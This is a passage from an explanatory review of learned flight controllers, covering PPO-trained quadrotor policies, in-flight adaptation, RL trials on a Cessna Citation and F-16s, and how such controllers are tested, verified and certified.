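The network that Lagos Suarez and colleagues trained has 17 inputs, which cover the position error, orientation error, velocity, rate of rotation and last four commands. Two layers of 64 units connect these inputs to the four motor speeds. The network has about 5,600 adjustable numbers, compared with 36 in the single-layer network of 2008. To train a network of this size, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a gradient-based method.

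During training, a PPO policy picks each command at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, so the agent tries slightly different things. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each state. PPO makes a command more likely if the flight then goes better than the critic predicted (a positive advantage A), and less likely if it goes worse (a negative A).

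The flights come from the old policy, so they contain little information about a policy that would fly very differently. PPO therefore limits each change. Let ratio be the new probability of a command divided by the old one. PPO adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Lagos Suarez and colleagues set ε to 0.15, which makes the upper limit 1.15. If a command had a probability density of 0.20 and an advantage of 2, raising the density to 0.23 would increase the expression from 2 to 2.3. Raising the density further would not increase the expression, because the clipped ratio would stay at 1.15. The program makes several passes over the same flights, then discards them and collects new ones with the changed policy. The Madrid team had also limited how far each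 new policy could move from the old one, but did so to avoid crashes.

The researchers also have to design a reward that works both far from the target and close to it. For a horizontal distance d, the standard version gives

0.25 × (0.6 × exp(−0.5 d²) + 0.4 × exp(−20 d²))

The term with 0.5 falls off slowly with distance, so it still rewards progress when the drone is a metre or two away. But it is nearly flat close to the target, where an error of 10 centimetres would, with that term alone, reduce the reward by only about 0.001 per step. The narrower term raises the reduction to 0.019, about 15 times as much, so training rewards the policy more for removing the last few centimetres. Another term penalizes sudden changes in the commands, as the Stanford team's reward did.

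Training took 6 million steps, with four simulators running in parallel. Lagos Suarez and colleagues changed the shapes of the hills and the limits that end a flight to produce two policies, a fast "acrobatic" one and a slow one for inspecting structures. They tested each policy in 100 trials, and the final error stayed at about 2%.

Graphics processors can run far more simulators at once. Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Near-hover Position Controller for Vastly Different Quadcopters*, trained a policy for 100 million steps on a desktop computer in about two hours. Each step covered two milliseconds, so the training included about 56 hours of simulated flight and ran about 28 times faster than real time. Some later systems train a quadrotor policy within seconds.

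### One policy for many quadrotors

Zhang and colleagues wanted a policy that could fly quadrotors of very different sizes without any adjustment. They used domain randomization, which changes the simulator from one training flight to the next. If the range is wide enough, a real aircraft is just one more variation. FGHH, the helicopter task with unknown dynamics, followed the same idea, but Zhang and colleagues varied their aircraft much more:

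- the mass ranged from 142 to 950 grams;
- the arms that hold the motors ranged from 4.6 to 20 centimetres;
- the top motor speed ranged from 707 to 4,895 radians per second;
- the aircraft carried an extra load of 10% to 50% of its own mass.

The simulator also changed the aircraft's mass and how it was distributed at a random moment in each five-second flight, as if the aircraft had suddenly picked something up.

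A policy without information about the aircraft it is flying can't handle this range well. The thrust that just supports a 950-gram aircraft would accelerate a 142-gram one upwards at almost 6 g. So in the first stage of training, the policy received six extra numbers that summarized 18 properties of the simulated aircraft. These numbers are not available on a real aircraft, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate them from the last 400 states and commands, which cover 0.8 seconds of flight. If high motor speeds produce little acceleration, for example, the aircraft is probably heavy. By contrast, the agents in FGHH needed at least one ten-minute flight and a new round of evolution to adapt to an unknown helicopter.

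The learned policy does only part of the flying. A conventional controller compares the aircraft's position with the target and calculates the thrust and rotation rates needed to reach it. The policy then sets the four motor speeds 500 times a second to produce that thrust and those rotation rates.

Zhang and colleagues flew the same policy on two real quadrotors, weighing 177 and 792 grams. They compared it with a conventional PID controller, which corrects errors according to their size, duration and rate of change. They had tuned a PID controller for each aircraft and given it the correct mass. In undisturbed hovering, both methods succeeded in all five flights on each aircraft. The learned policy's height error was slightly smaller than the PID controller's on the small quadrotor (5 centimetres against 6), but larger on the big one (3 centimetres against 1).

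The learned policy's advantage appeared when a 30-gram wrench was fixed to the small quadrotor. The policy succeeded in all five flights, while the PID controller failed every time. This is strong evidence that the policy adapts to a load that a fixed controller cannot handle, but weak evidence that it is reliable, since five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### Hovering while the wind changes

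Domain randomization normally draws new conditions for every flight. Karasahin and colleagues studied a harder case, in which conditions stay the same for a long time and then change. They trained hovering agents for 20 million steps and changed the wind speed between 1.5 and 3 m/s every 2 million steps.

An agent trained with ordinary PPO hovered well at first, but its performance collapsed after about 10 million steps. More and more units in its network had become dormant, contributing almost nothing to the output. This left the network with less capacity to learn about a new wind, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity.

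One remedy is L2 regularization, which subtracts a penalty for large weights. Karasahin and colleagues combined it with a mechanism of their own, RECOM, which changes the size of the learning steps according to whether recent results have improved or worsened. They then tested the finished policies in a wind of 3 m/s:

| Training method | Flights that reached and held the target |
|---|---|
| PPO | 30% |
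| PPO with L2 regularization | 88% |
| PPO with L2 regularization and RECOM | 90% |

The researchers describe ten test flights per policy, from different starting points, but ten flights cannot give a success rate of 88%. The figures would fit 50 flights, perhaps ten for each of five training runs, with 15, 44 and 45 successes. In that case, RECOM succeeded on only one more flight than L2 regularization alone. The improvement from L2 regularization itself is much too large to be due to chance.

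Even the best method failed in one flight out of ten in a light breeze. The multi-layer networks that Koppejan and Whiteson evolved never crashed the helicopter in the ten winds used for training, some of which were stronger than that breeze. The comparison is rough, because the helicopter started on its target and a failed quadrotor flight does not necessarily end in a crash. Karasahin and colleagues also acknowledge that model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a model to plan a short way ahead, can hover to within a centimetre. They used hovering as a convenient test of how agents keep learning.

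### Why a real aircraft behaves differently

A policy can do well in simulation and still fail on a real aircraft because the simulator leaves something out. One common omission is the time motors take to change speed. In Karasahin's simulator, a motor has a time constant of 0.05 seconds, so it completes about 63% of a requested change in speed after 50 milliseconds and 95% after 150. A policy that sends 500 commands a second sends 25 in those first 50 milliseconds. If it was trained in a simulator with instant motors, it will probably react to the slow response as if it were a weak one, increase its commands and overshoot.

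Other differences come from delayed sensor readings, air stirred up by the propellers, and wear on the aircraft. A battery also supplies less power as it runs down, so a simulator that matched the aircraft at take-off would be slightly wrong a few minutes later.

Researchers can add known effects to the simulator, as Zhang and colleagues did with motor lag and a 10-millisecond delay in the readings, neither of which the 2008 hovering task had. Researchers can randomize whatever they cannot measure. They can also record real flights, correct the simulator and train again, as the Stanford team did with its helicopters. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of these methods. A policy trained with randomization can do much worse in conditions outside its training range, and retraining takes a lot of data and has to start again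 whenever the aircraft changes.

Many policies request a total thrust and three rotation rates, which a fast conventional controller on the aircraft turns into motor speeds. This makes the policy less dependent on an exact model of the motors but sacrifices some performance. Ren and colleagues calculated that their quadrotor's fastest possible lap of a figure-eight course would take 2.24 seconds with limited rotation-rate commands and 2.02 seconds with direct control of each rotor's thrust.

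Ren and colleagues report that policies trained by RL have beaten expert human pilots in drone races, and Karasahin and colleagues mention contests against world champions. These victories show that a learned policy can fly a real aircraft very close to its limits. They are weaker evidence about safety, since a drone that crashes in one heat can still win the others. Races also take place on known courses, and the racing policies, like most learned quadrotor controllers, do not change after training.

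### Learning during a real flight

Ren and colleagues built a quadrotor that keeps learning in the air. It weighs 192 grams, and its policy requests thrust and rotation rates 50 times a second. The policy starts out cautious, after a few seconds of training on a simple model. The system then repeats a cycle much like Koppejan and Whiteson's incremental method:

1. Fly the current policy and record what happens.
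2. Correct the model so that it fits the recent flight data.
3. Improve the policy in the corrected model.
4. Speed up the course if the quadrotor is following it closely, or slow it down if not.

The model calculates the quadrotor's acceleration as

thrust along its own axis − gravity + a correction

A small neural network learns the correction, which depends on position, velocity, orientation and command. The network can represent both a steady wind and a fan that blows across one part of a course, while the constant D terms in the helicopter model could not represent the fan. It also learns a correction to the rotation rates, because the aircraft never turns exactly as the policy commands.

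Koppejan and Whiteson's agent ran tens of thousands of simulated flights between two scored flights. Ren and colleagues need far fewer calculations because their model, like the one Schäfer and colleagues used, is differentiable. Correcting the model takes about three seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and improving the policy takes about six. The quadrotor keeps flying with the old policy in the meantime.

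A policy can also learn to exploit a model's errors, as the evolved helicopter policies probably did. To limit this, every simulated flight is short and starts from a state that the real quadrotor has just been in, so the errors have little time to build up.

A single number, α, sets the pace of the course. Halving α halves the time allowed for the same path, which doubles the speed and quadruples the acceleration. The program adjusts α to reduce

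λ₁ × α + λ₂ × (penalty for tracking errors above a limit)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of speed and accuracy. While the quadrotor stays close to its path, the penalty is almost zero and the program keeps shortening the time. Once the predicted error passes the limit, the penalty takes over and the program slows the course down.

On a course that ran back and forth along a straight line, the top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s after about 100 seconds of flight. On the figure-eight, it rose from 2.2 to 7.2 m/s. The best figure-eight lap took 2.60 seconds, fairly close to the theoretical limit of 2.24. The best lap on the straight course took 2.30 seconds, further from its limit of 1.49. Ren and colleagues attribute this larger gap to delays, sudden reversals and air resistance that the calculated limit does not account for.

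The researchers then clipped the propellers and added a 60-gram load, nearly a third of the quadrotor's weight. The tracking error was large at first but fell sharply after one update of the model. The quadrotor then sped up again, to a lower top speed that suited its condition. In another test, it flew past three landmarks while a fan blew at it, and about two minutes of learning cut its time from 12 seconds to 7.

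The policy can learn this quickly partly because the experimental setup makes the task easier. Cameras around the room measure the quadrotor's position 100 times a second, a computer on the ground does the learning, and the path contains no obstacles. Fixed limits cap the policy's commands, and a conventional controller converts them into motor speeds. The penalty for tracking errors discourages dangerous speeds but cannot rule them out. Ren and colleagues report speeds, lap times and errors, but no crash rate.

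### Neural networks on a NASA fighter

Learning on full-size aircraft began well before these quadrotor experiments. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes a programme in which NASA and Boeing flew neural networks on a modified F-15B fighter between 1999 and 2009. In the first flights, networks trained beforehand estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls. In 2003, another network corrected those estimates during flight, but the control system did not use the corrections.

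A network that was learning in flight did not change the commands themselves until 2006, when it was added to a conventional controller. Pilots flew with and without it under structural damage and control-surface faults. The network generally made pitch much easier to control under structural damage. Under control-surface faults, it sometimes improved pitch control slightly, but it also made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and make each other worse. A modified version did considerably better in 2009, shortly before the programme ended.

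These networks were not RL agents, because they corrected control errors and did not learn from rewards. Their mixed results are still relevant because the pilot was part of the system. A controller that works well with computer-generated commands may behave differently when a person is reacting to it.

### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

Between November 2022 and December 2023, researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology conducted flights in which an RL agent controlled a Cessna Citation II business jet. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, call these the first flights of an on-line RL controller on an aircraft certified under CS-25, the European rules for large aeroplanes.

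The agent contained no neural network. It described the aircraft with a small local model:

next change in state = F × latest change in state + G × change in control

G is the strength of the control, like K in the helicopter's equations. The agent estimated future penalties with a quadratic formula and chose the control change that minimized them. Its discount factor was 0.4, compared with 1 in the hovering task, so a penalty five steps ahead was weighted at about 1%. The jet's agent also had a much narrower job, which was to make the aircraft rotate at a requested rate.

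The agent controlled one axis at a time, using either the elevator to follow a computer-generated pitch rate or the ailerons and rudder to follow a computer-generated roll rate. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) explain that the agent started every trial with no knowledge of the aircraft, because the researchers erased what it had learned in the previous one. Preset control movements first gave it about 20 seconds of data for an initial model. In the early trials, it then learned a policy for 40 seconds and kept it fixed. In the later trials, it continued to update both the model and the policy until the end.

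Pilots were on board throughout. Their yoke and pedals were mechanically connected to the control surfaces, and the jet's autopilot motors engage through a clutch, so the pilots could presumably disconnect the agent and fly by hand. Engineers watched the agent's data live on one computer and could change its settings on another.

| Campaign | Trials | Failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two models had the wrong sign; one roll response oscillated; once the jet left level flight |
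| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The jet left level flight after too short a learning phase |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Both times, the crew extended the flaps to 40 degrees and back while the agent was learning |

A wrong sign in G is dangerous because the agent then treats a control as reversed. If the nose is rising too fast, the agent moves the elevator in the direction that makes it rise faster. A few FGHH helicopters do have a reversed control, but the Citation's controls were normal, and the agent had learned the wrong sign from 20 seconds of data.

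The later trials went much better, and the agent behaved similarly when the researchers repeated a trial in the same conditions. The crew also lowered the landing gear once and extended the flaps to 15 degrees three times while the agent was flying, and all four trials succeeded. When the flaps were at 40 degrees before the agent took over, it still followed the commands, though with slight oscillations. Its learned values differed most between normal flight and full flaps, which suggests that it was adapting its policy and not merely tolerating the change. But both attempts to move the flaps through their full range during learning failed.

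Overall, 29 of the 36 trials met the researchers' specifications. These were fairly lenient, since two of the trials that met them had an "oscillatory response". If a typical trial lasted about 100 seconds, the 36 trials total only about an hour of flight. The researchers developed the agent to help pilots after a fault, but they have not yet tested it with a failed engine, or systematically in turbulence.

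Deep RL has been slower to reach the Citation jet. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes a neural-network controller that moves all three kinds of control surface on a simulated Citation, 100 times a second. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and a test on the real jet was still only planned. The agent that did fly had a few parameters that engineers could inspect after each trial. This let them trace a failure to a wrong sign, which would be much harder in a network with thousands of weights.

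### AI agents in F-16 fighters

The US Air Force has gone furthest in giving AI agents control of full-size aircraft. It mainly tests them on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The US defence research agency DARPA (2026) credits earlier X-62A flights with proving that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight. In 2024, an AI-controlled F-16 carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

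In 2026 the agents had to find their targets with a sensor, an infrared pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts with the pod in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A guided itself into position against a T-38, a jet trainer. These agents decide where the jet should go, a far broader task than following a roll rate in the Citation.

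The X-62 VISTA follows AI commands only within limits that its users set (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*). These limits can stop an agent from requesting a manoeuvre that is too violent, but a sequence of permitted commands could still put the aircraft in danger.

The Air Force is also converting ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes the flights as piloted. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes them as "human-on-the-loop", which means that the agent acts without asking for approval while a person supervises and can step in.

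The record of the Citation's 36 trials lists every failure and its likely cause, so other engineers can learn from it. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 27 successful intercepts without knowing how many the agents attempted and how often a person had to take over.

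## How are learned flight controllers tested, and what can the tests prove?

Engineers can test a learned controller by flying it in randomly varied conditions, disabling part of the aircraft, or searching for conditions that make the controller fail. They can also try to prove mathematically that it stays within stated limits. Random tests can only show that failure is probably rare. A proof covers every case in the range it describes, but so far researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks and a few seconds of flight.

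### Random disturbances

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor along curved paths and compared it with a geometric controller, a conventional design that works in two stages. The first stage calculates the acceleration needed to return to the path and the tilt that would produce it. The second calculates the torque needed to reach that tilt.

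In one test, the researchers randomly varied the aircraft's mass, resistance to rotation and thrust within a 20% range around their usual values. In another, they simulated the motors more realistically, with a lag and a limit on their thrust. Each controller flew 1,000 times in each test. The table gives the average position error.

| Test | Conditions during training or tuning | Learned controller | Geometric controller |
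|---|---|---|---|
| Varied mass, inertia and thrust | No variation | 12.4 cm | 16.3 cm |
| Varied mass, inertia and thrust | 20% variation | 11.9 cm | 16.1 cm |
| Varied mass, inertia and thrust | 40% variation | 11.3 cm | 21.6 cm |
| Realistic motors | Ideal motors | 85.6 cm | 23.4 cm |
| Realistic motors | Realistic motors | 16.4 cm | 18.3 cm |

The learned controller performed well with the wrong mass, even when it had trained on a single aircraft. But when tested with realistic motors, a policy trained with ideal motors had about five times the error of one trained with realistic motors. The geometric controller lost much less accuracy. Random tests can reveal only problems with the things the testers chose to vary, so the policy trained with ideal motors would have passed any number of tests that varied only the mass.

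Tests can also vary the wind, sensor errors and delays. Saj, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Vision-based Ship Landing of UAVs*, trained a quadrotor to land on a moving ship. Some training flights had a steady wind of up to 10 m/s, some had a sudden change of up to 5 m/s, and others had wind that swung back and forth every 10 to 50 seconds. The researchers also randomized the errors in the camera-based position estimate and the delays in the vision and control systems.

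Saj and colleagues report that the policy did better than a nonlinear PID controller, both in simulation and with a real quadrotor above a small moving deck. The wind in these tests changed more slowly than in GHH-09, where it could swing ten times a second, so the controller had plenty of time to respond to each swing. They also point out that a PID controller's performance depends on its gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to errors, and that good gains are hard to find. A learned policy may therefore beat a PID controller because the PID controller was poorly tuned.

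### Is the conventional controller given a fair chance?

Kunapuli and colleagues found three ways earlier quadrotor studies had favoured the learned controller. Researchers trained the learned controller on the same score they later used to judge it, but usually set the conventional controller's gains by hand until it flew well enough. They also trained the learned controller on flights like those in the test, but often tuned the conventional one while it hovered and then tested it on fast paths. Finally, the learned controller was often given the upcoming path, while the conventional one could react only after the target moved.

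The review lists four RL studies with a conventional baseline, and all four optimized only the learned controller for the objective.

To make the comparison fair, Kunapuli and colleagues used an optimization program to choose the geometric controller's eight gains, with the learned controller's reward and the same kinds of path. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path. In 1,000 flights with an ordinary quadrotor, the learned controller had an average position error of 11.9 centimetres, against 15.8 for the geometric controller. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm, the learned controller again had the smaller position error, but the geometric controller earned slightly more reward (13.8 out of 15, against 13.6).

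The learned controller recovers faster from a large initial error, but it keeps a small steady error however long it flies, while the geometric controller eventually settles exactly on the path. The length of a test can therefore determine which controller scores better. A ten-minute hover that starts on the target, like the 2008 benchmark, would probably favour the geometric controller because almost all of the score depends on the steady error.

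The learned controller has a clear advantage when time is short. In a simulated ball-catching test, the quadrotor with the arm had to reach a ball before it fell past. Given 1.53 seconds, the learned controller caught every ball and the geometric one caught 49%. Given 1.99 seconds, the learned controller caught 99% and the geometric one caught 97%. Part of the gap came from what the controllers could observe, since the learned one tracked the tip of the arm and the geometric one tracked the aircraft's centre of mass. But a learned controller that saw only the centre of mass still caught 85% at 1.53 seconds.

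Even a well-tuned baseline can be the wrong choice. In the wrench experiment, Zhang's group compared its adaptive policy with a PID controller that could not adapt to the extra load. A conventional controller that also estimated the aircraft's mass in flight would have been a much better test of whether learning helps.

### Injected faults

In a fault test, engineers damage the aircraft or make it behave as if it were damaged. For example, the flight computer can hold one control surface at a fixed angle, as though it had jammed, without sending the controller any information about the fault. Ren's group physically damaged its quadrotor by clipping the propellers.

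NASA and Boeing flew an F-15B with a learning network. Measurements and pilots' ratings showed that the network helped with structural damage but gave mixed results with control-surface faults.

Emami and colleagues explain why a learning controller can make a fault worse. The conventional part of the F-15B's system used a model of the aircraft to calculate the commands that would produce the desired motion, and the network added a correction. After a fault, the model is wrong and the errors grow. If the network learns quickly to remove them, it can react so strongly that the control surfaces reach their limits, or excite vibrations that the model leaves out. If it learns slowly, the aircraft flies badly for longer.

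In the improved 2009 version, the engineers changed the network's inputs, made its weights shrink gradually unless the data kept them large, and made it ignore small errors. Emami and colleagues say the programme showed that complexity and unpredictable behaviour after unexpected faults could be serious concerns, particularly in aircraft with people on board. In 2009 NASA began another project to find simpler adaptive controllers, partly because engineers would be able to verify them.

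Fault testing is also hard to complete because there are so many possible faults. If an aircraft has seven control surfaces and each can jam at 20 different angles, there are 140 single faults and 8,400 pairs. Each could happen at many speeds and altitudes, and at any point in a manoeuvre. Engineers can fly only a few of these combinations, so they need a way to find the dangerous ones.

### Searching for the conditions that cause a crash

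A computer can search for dangerous conditions if it has a number that measures how close each flight came to a crash. A record of "crashed" or "did not crash" gives the search little to work with, because all safe flights look equally good. One solution is to calculate a margin for each quantity that has a limit:

margin = 1 − |value| / limit

The score for the whole flight is the smallest margin of any quantity at any moment. In the hovering benchmark, the limits include 20 metres from the target and 30 degrees of tilt. If a helicopter drifts up to 5 metres and tilts up to 10 degrees, its margins are 0.75 and 0.67, so the flight scores 0.67. If it drifts up to 4 metres and tilts up to 27 degrees, its margins are 0.80 and 0.10, so the flight scores 0.10. The second flight scores lower because it came much closer to a crash, even though it stayed nearer the target. A negative score means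 the helicopter crashed.

The search program changes the wind a little, repeats the flight and keeps the change if the controller's score falls. An evolutionary algorithm can also do the search, using a population of winds instead of networks. Either search can be far more efficient than random testing. If one wind in 1,000 causes a crash, 300 random winds have only a 26% chance of including one that does.

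Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024), in *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, used RL to search for failures. In their system, AITester, engineers first write formal requirements for how the aircraft should behave. An RL agent then chooses actions, such as taking off or landing, in a flight simulator. It gets more reward for actions that suit the current stage of flight and break more requirements.

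In tests on ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot with conventional control, AITester found scenarios in which the autopilot departed from its expected behaviour. It also found four types of fault in the displays of a ground control station. AITester does not need access to the autopilot's internal workings, so the same approach could test a neural network. But a reward that counts broken requirements is less informative than a margin, because it gives a near miss the same score as a safe flight. A broken requirement also does not necessarily mean a crash.

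When a search finds a failure, engineers have a definite case to study, but they don't learn how often it would happen in service, because the program looked for unusual conditions. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report a test that shows how much a search can miss. Its designers built networks with violations that were hard to find by following gradients, the usual method. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that relied on this method, found none of them, while the competition's winner found 45. SuperSimple still did well on the main set of problems as a whole, where it found 1,007 violations and the winner found 1,182.

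### Proving limits on a network's output

To rule out a violation, a program has to account for every possible input. The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to replace its very large table of precomputed advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for different turn advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

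A typical requirement is that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Distance, speed and angle vary continuously, so no number of test flights can cover every case. A verification program instead checks whole ranges of inputs.

A tiny network is enough to show how. Suppose it has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero:

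- a = max(0, x + 1)
- b = max(0, x)
- output = a − b

The simplest method follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. This range is correct but wider than necessary, because the calculation allows a to be at its highest while b is at its lowest, even though both depend on the same x.

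The best programs therefore keep formulas as well as ranges, and they split the problem into cases where a neuron changes its behaviour. When x is negative, b is zero and the output is x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. When x is positive, the output is (x + 1) − x, which is always 1. So the output always stays between 0 and 1. This confirms that it meets a requirement to stay below 1.5, which the simplest method could not have confirmed.

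Each neuron that can change its behaviour within the input range may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. In practice, many neurons behave the same way throughout the range, and the program can often check a large group of cases with one calculation.

Checking the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. The original researchers wrote ten requirements and applied four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. Some of these once took days, and some did not finish. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues gave each program just under two minutes per check, and three programs settled all 186. These programs proved that the requirement holds in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

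The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winning program proved all 18 of the requirements set for it, some of which concerned small changes to a single pixel. The same program settled only 123 of 200 checks on image networks with about 70,000 parameters but a more complicated design. One of the competition's benchmarks rewrites networks so that they give exactly the same outputs but are harder to check.

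Verification programs can also be wrong. One early prototype gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The program that finished fourth gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The organizers hope eventually to require each program to produce a proof that another program can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds its numbers, and programmers can't fully remove this mismatch. A requirement that holds by a tiny margin in the proof might therefore fail on the aircraft.

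### Following the aircraft through a flight

The ACAS Xu checks concern a single output of the network. To prove that a flight is safe, a program must also work out where that output takes the aircraft, feed the result back into the network, and repeat this for every command. At each step it calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in.

The difficulty is that a small amount of excess caution builds up. Suppose an aircraft's vertical speed v is between −1 and 1 m/s, and the controller brakes with an acceleration u = −2v. After a tenth of a second, the new speed is

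v + 0.1 × u = v − 0.2 × v = 0.8 × v

so the range shrinks by 20%. But a program that remembers only the ranges knows that v is between −1 and 1 and that u is between −2 and 2. It has to allow for the highest speed together with the strongest upward acceleration, which gives a range from −1.2 to 1.2. The range grows by 20% with every command. After 50 commands, the program would allow for speeds of about 9,000 m/s, while the real aircraft has practically stopped.

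Better programs record how the command depends on the state, which cancels most of this false growth. They use more flexible shapes than boxes, or polynomials with a bound on the remaining error. They can also divide the starting states into small groups and follow each group separately.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe what four such programs could do with 12 control problems. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Four of the problems involve aircraft or spacecraft:

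| Problem | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 5 seconds, 50 commands | Proved by two of the three programs that tried |
| Aeroplane stays within limits on sideways position and angles | 2 seconds, 20 commands | Violated |
| Aircraft keeps its vertical distance from another | 10 seconds, 10 advisories | 3 cases proved, 5 violated |
| Spacecraft approaches another without exceeding a speed limit | 40 seconds, 40 commands | Unresolved |

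The quadrotor's network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Along each axis, the quadrotor could start up to 0.4 metres from zero, with a velocity of up to 0.4 metres per second in either direction. One program, CORA, proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor met the requirement. Another, CROWN-Reach, divided the starting states into 1,024 groups and took almost an hour. The third, JuliaReach, succeeded only with a range of starting states 100 times narrower in each of the six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

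This is a strong result for five seconds of flight because it covers every starting state in the range. But the model does not include wind or sensor error, and the requirement concerns only height, so the proof does not rule out sideways drift. A ten-minute flight in the hovering benchmark lasts 120 times as long and involves 120 times as many commands.

When the aeroplane started with the highest permitted speeds and angles, its controller let it cross the sideways limit within 0.7 seconds. Under the model's equations, an aeroplane with no control forces would have taken about 0.8 seconds from the same start, so the controller made this case slightly worse. One counterexample is enough to show that the controller doesn't meet the requirement, and the programs confirmed this one in a few seconds.

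The collision-avoidance results are easier to misread. Networks related to those of ACAS Xu advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is already descending towards it. A violation occurs if the vertical gap falls below 100 feet within the next ten seconds, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally.

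What a proof or a violation shows depends on the requirement being tested. In four of the five violations, no advice could have kept the aircraft apart. If one aircraft starts 129 feet above the other and is sinking at 25.5 feet per second, even the strongest climb in the model leaves a gap of 99.5 feet after two seconds. At 28.5 feet per second, the gap is smaller. In the fifth violation, at 22.5 feet per second, the advice keeps the aircraft apart if the pilot responds with medium strength, but not if the pilot makes the worst permitted choice.

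RL produced the spacecraft's controller, and no verification program could fully solve that problem. The set of reachable states that CORA calculated kept growing, although simulated flights looked stable. JuliaReach completed a proof after halving the range of starting speeds.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In another of the problems, a simple robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary RL policy, but two seconds to verify a policy trained on whole sets of states instead of individual ones. Designers can therefore make verification easier by planning for it before they train the network, which is also the idea behind controllers that are safe by construction.

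### One failure in a billion hours

European and American rules for large passenger aeroplanes require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which the regulators' guidance interprets as an average of about one in a billion flight hours or less. If failures happen at a constant rate, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the same calculation used for the crash-free competition runs. Flying day and night, 1,000 aircraft would need about 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then changed the controller to correct the fault, they could no longer simply count the earlier hours.

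Simulation is much faster than real flight. The simulator that Kunapuli and colleagues used runs about 175,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. If each step is one command and the controller gives 50 commands a second, the simulator runs 3,500 times faster than real time. A thousand such processors could simulate three billion hours of flight in about five weeks.

But this would establish the failure rate only in the simulator. The policy trained with ideal motors could have flown all three billion hours with them and still performed terribly with realistic ones. Engineers could rely on the result only if they were almost certain that their simulator left out nothing important, which they can't establish through simulated flights alone.

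Engineers meet the requirement for hardware partly through redundancy. If three independent components each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. About 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the rate of one failure in 1,000 hours for each component. Three copies of the same neural network do not provide this protection, because they have the same weights and an input that makes one fail will make them all fail.

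Regulators therefore judge software mainly by how developers write and check it. The usual standard is DO-178C, which Sartaj and colleagues cite as a reason for their work on automated testing. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code to written requirements and run tests that exercise every decision in it. A neural network fits this standard badly. Its code is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds numbers, so a few tests can exercise all of it. But its behaviour comes from the weights, which nobody can trace individually to requirements.

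Regulators have begun to fill this gap, so far mostly for networks that do not change after training. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. The guidance does not yet cover RL or systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of proposed specifications for trustworthy AI.

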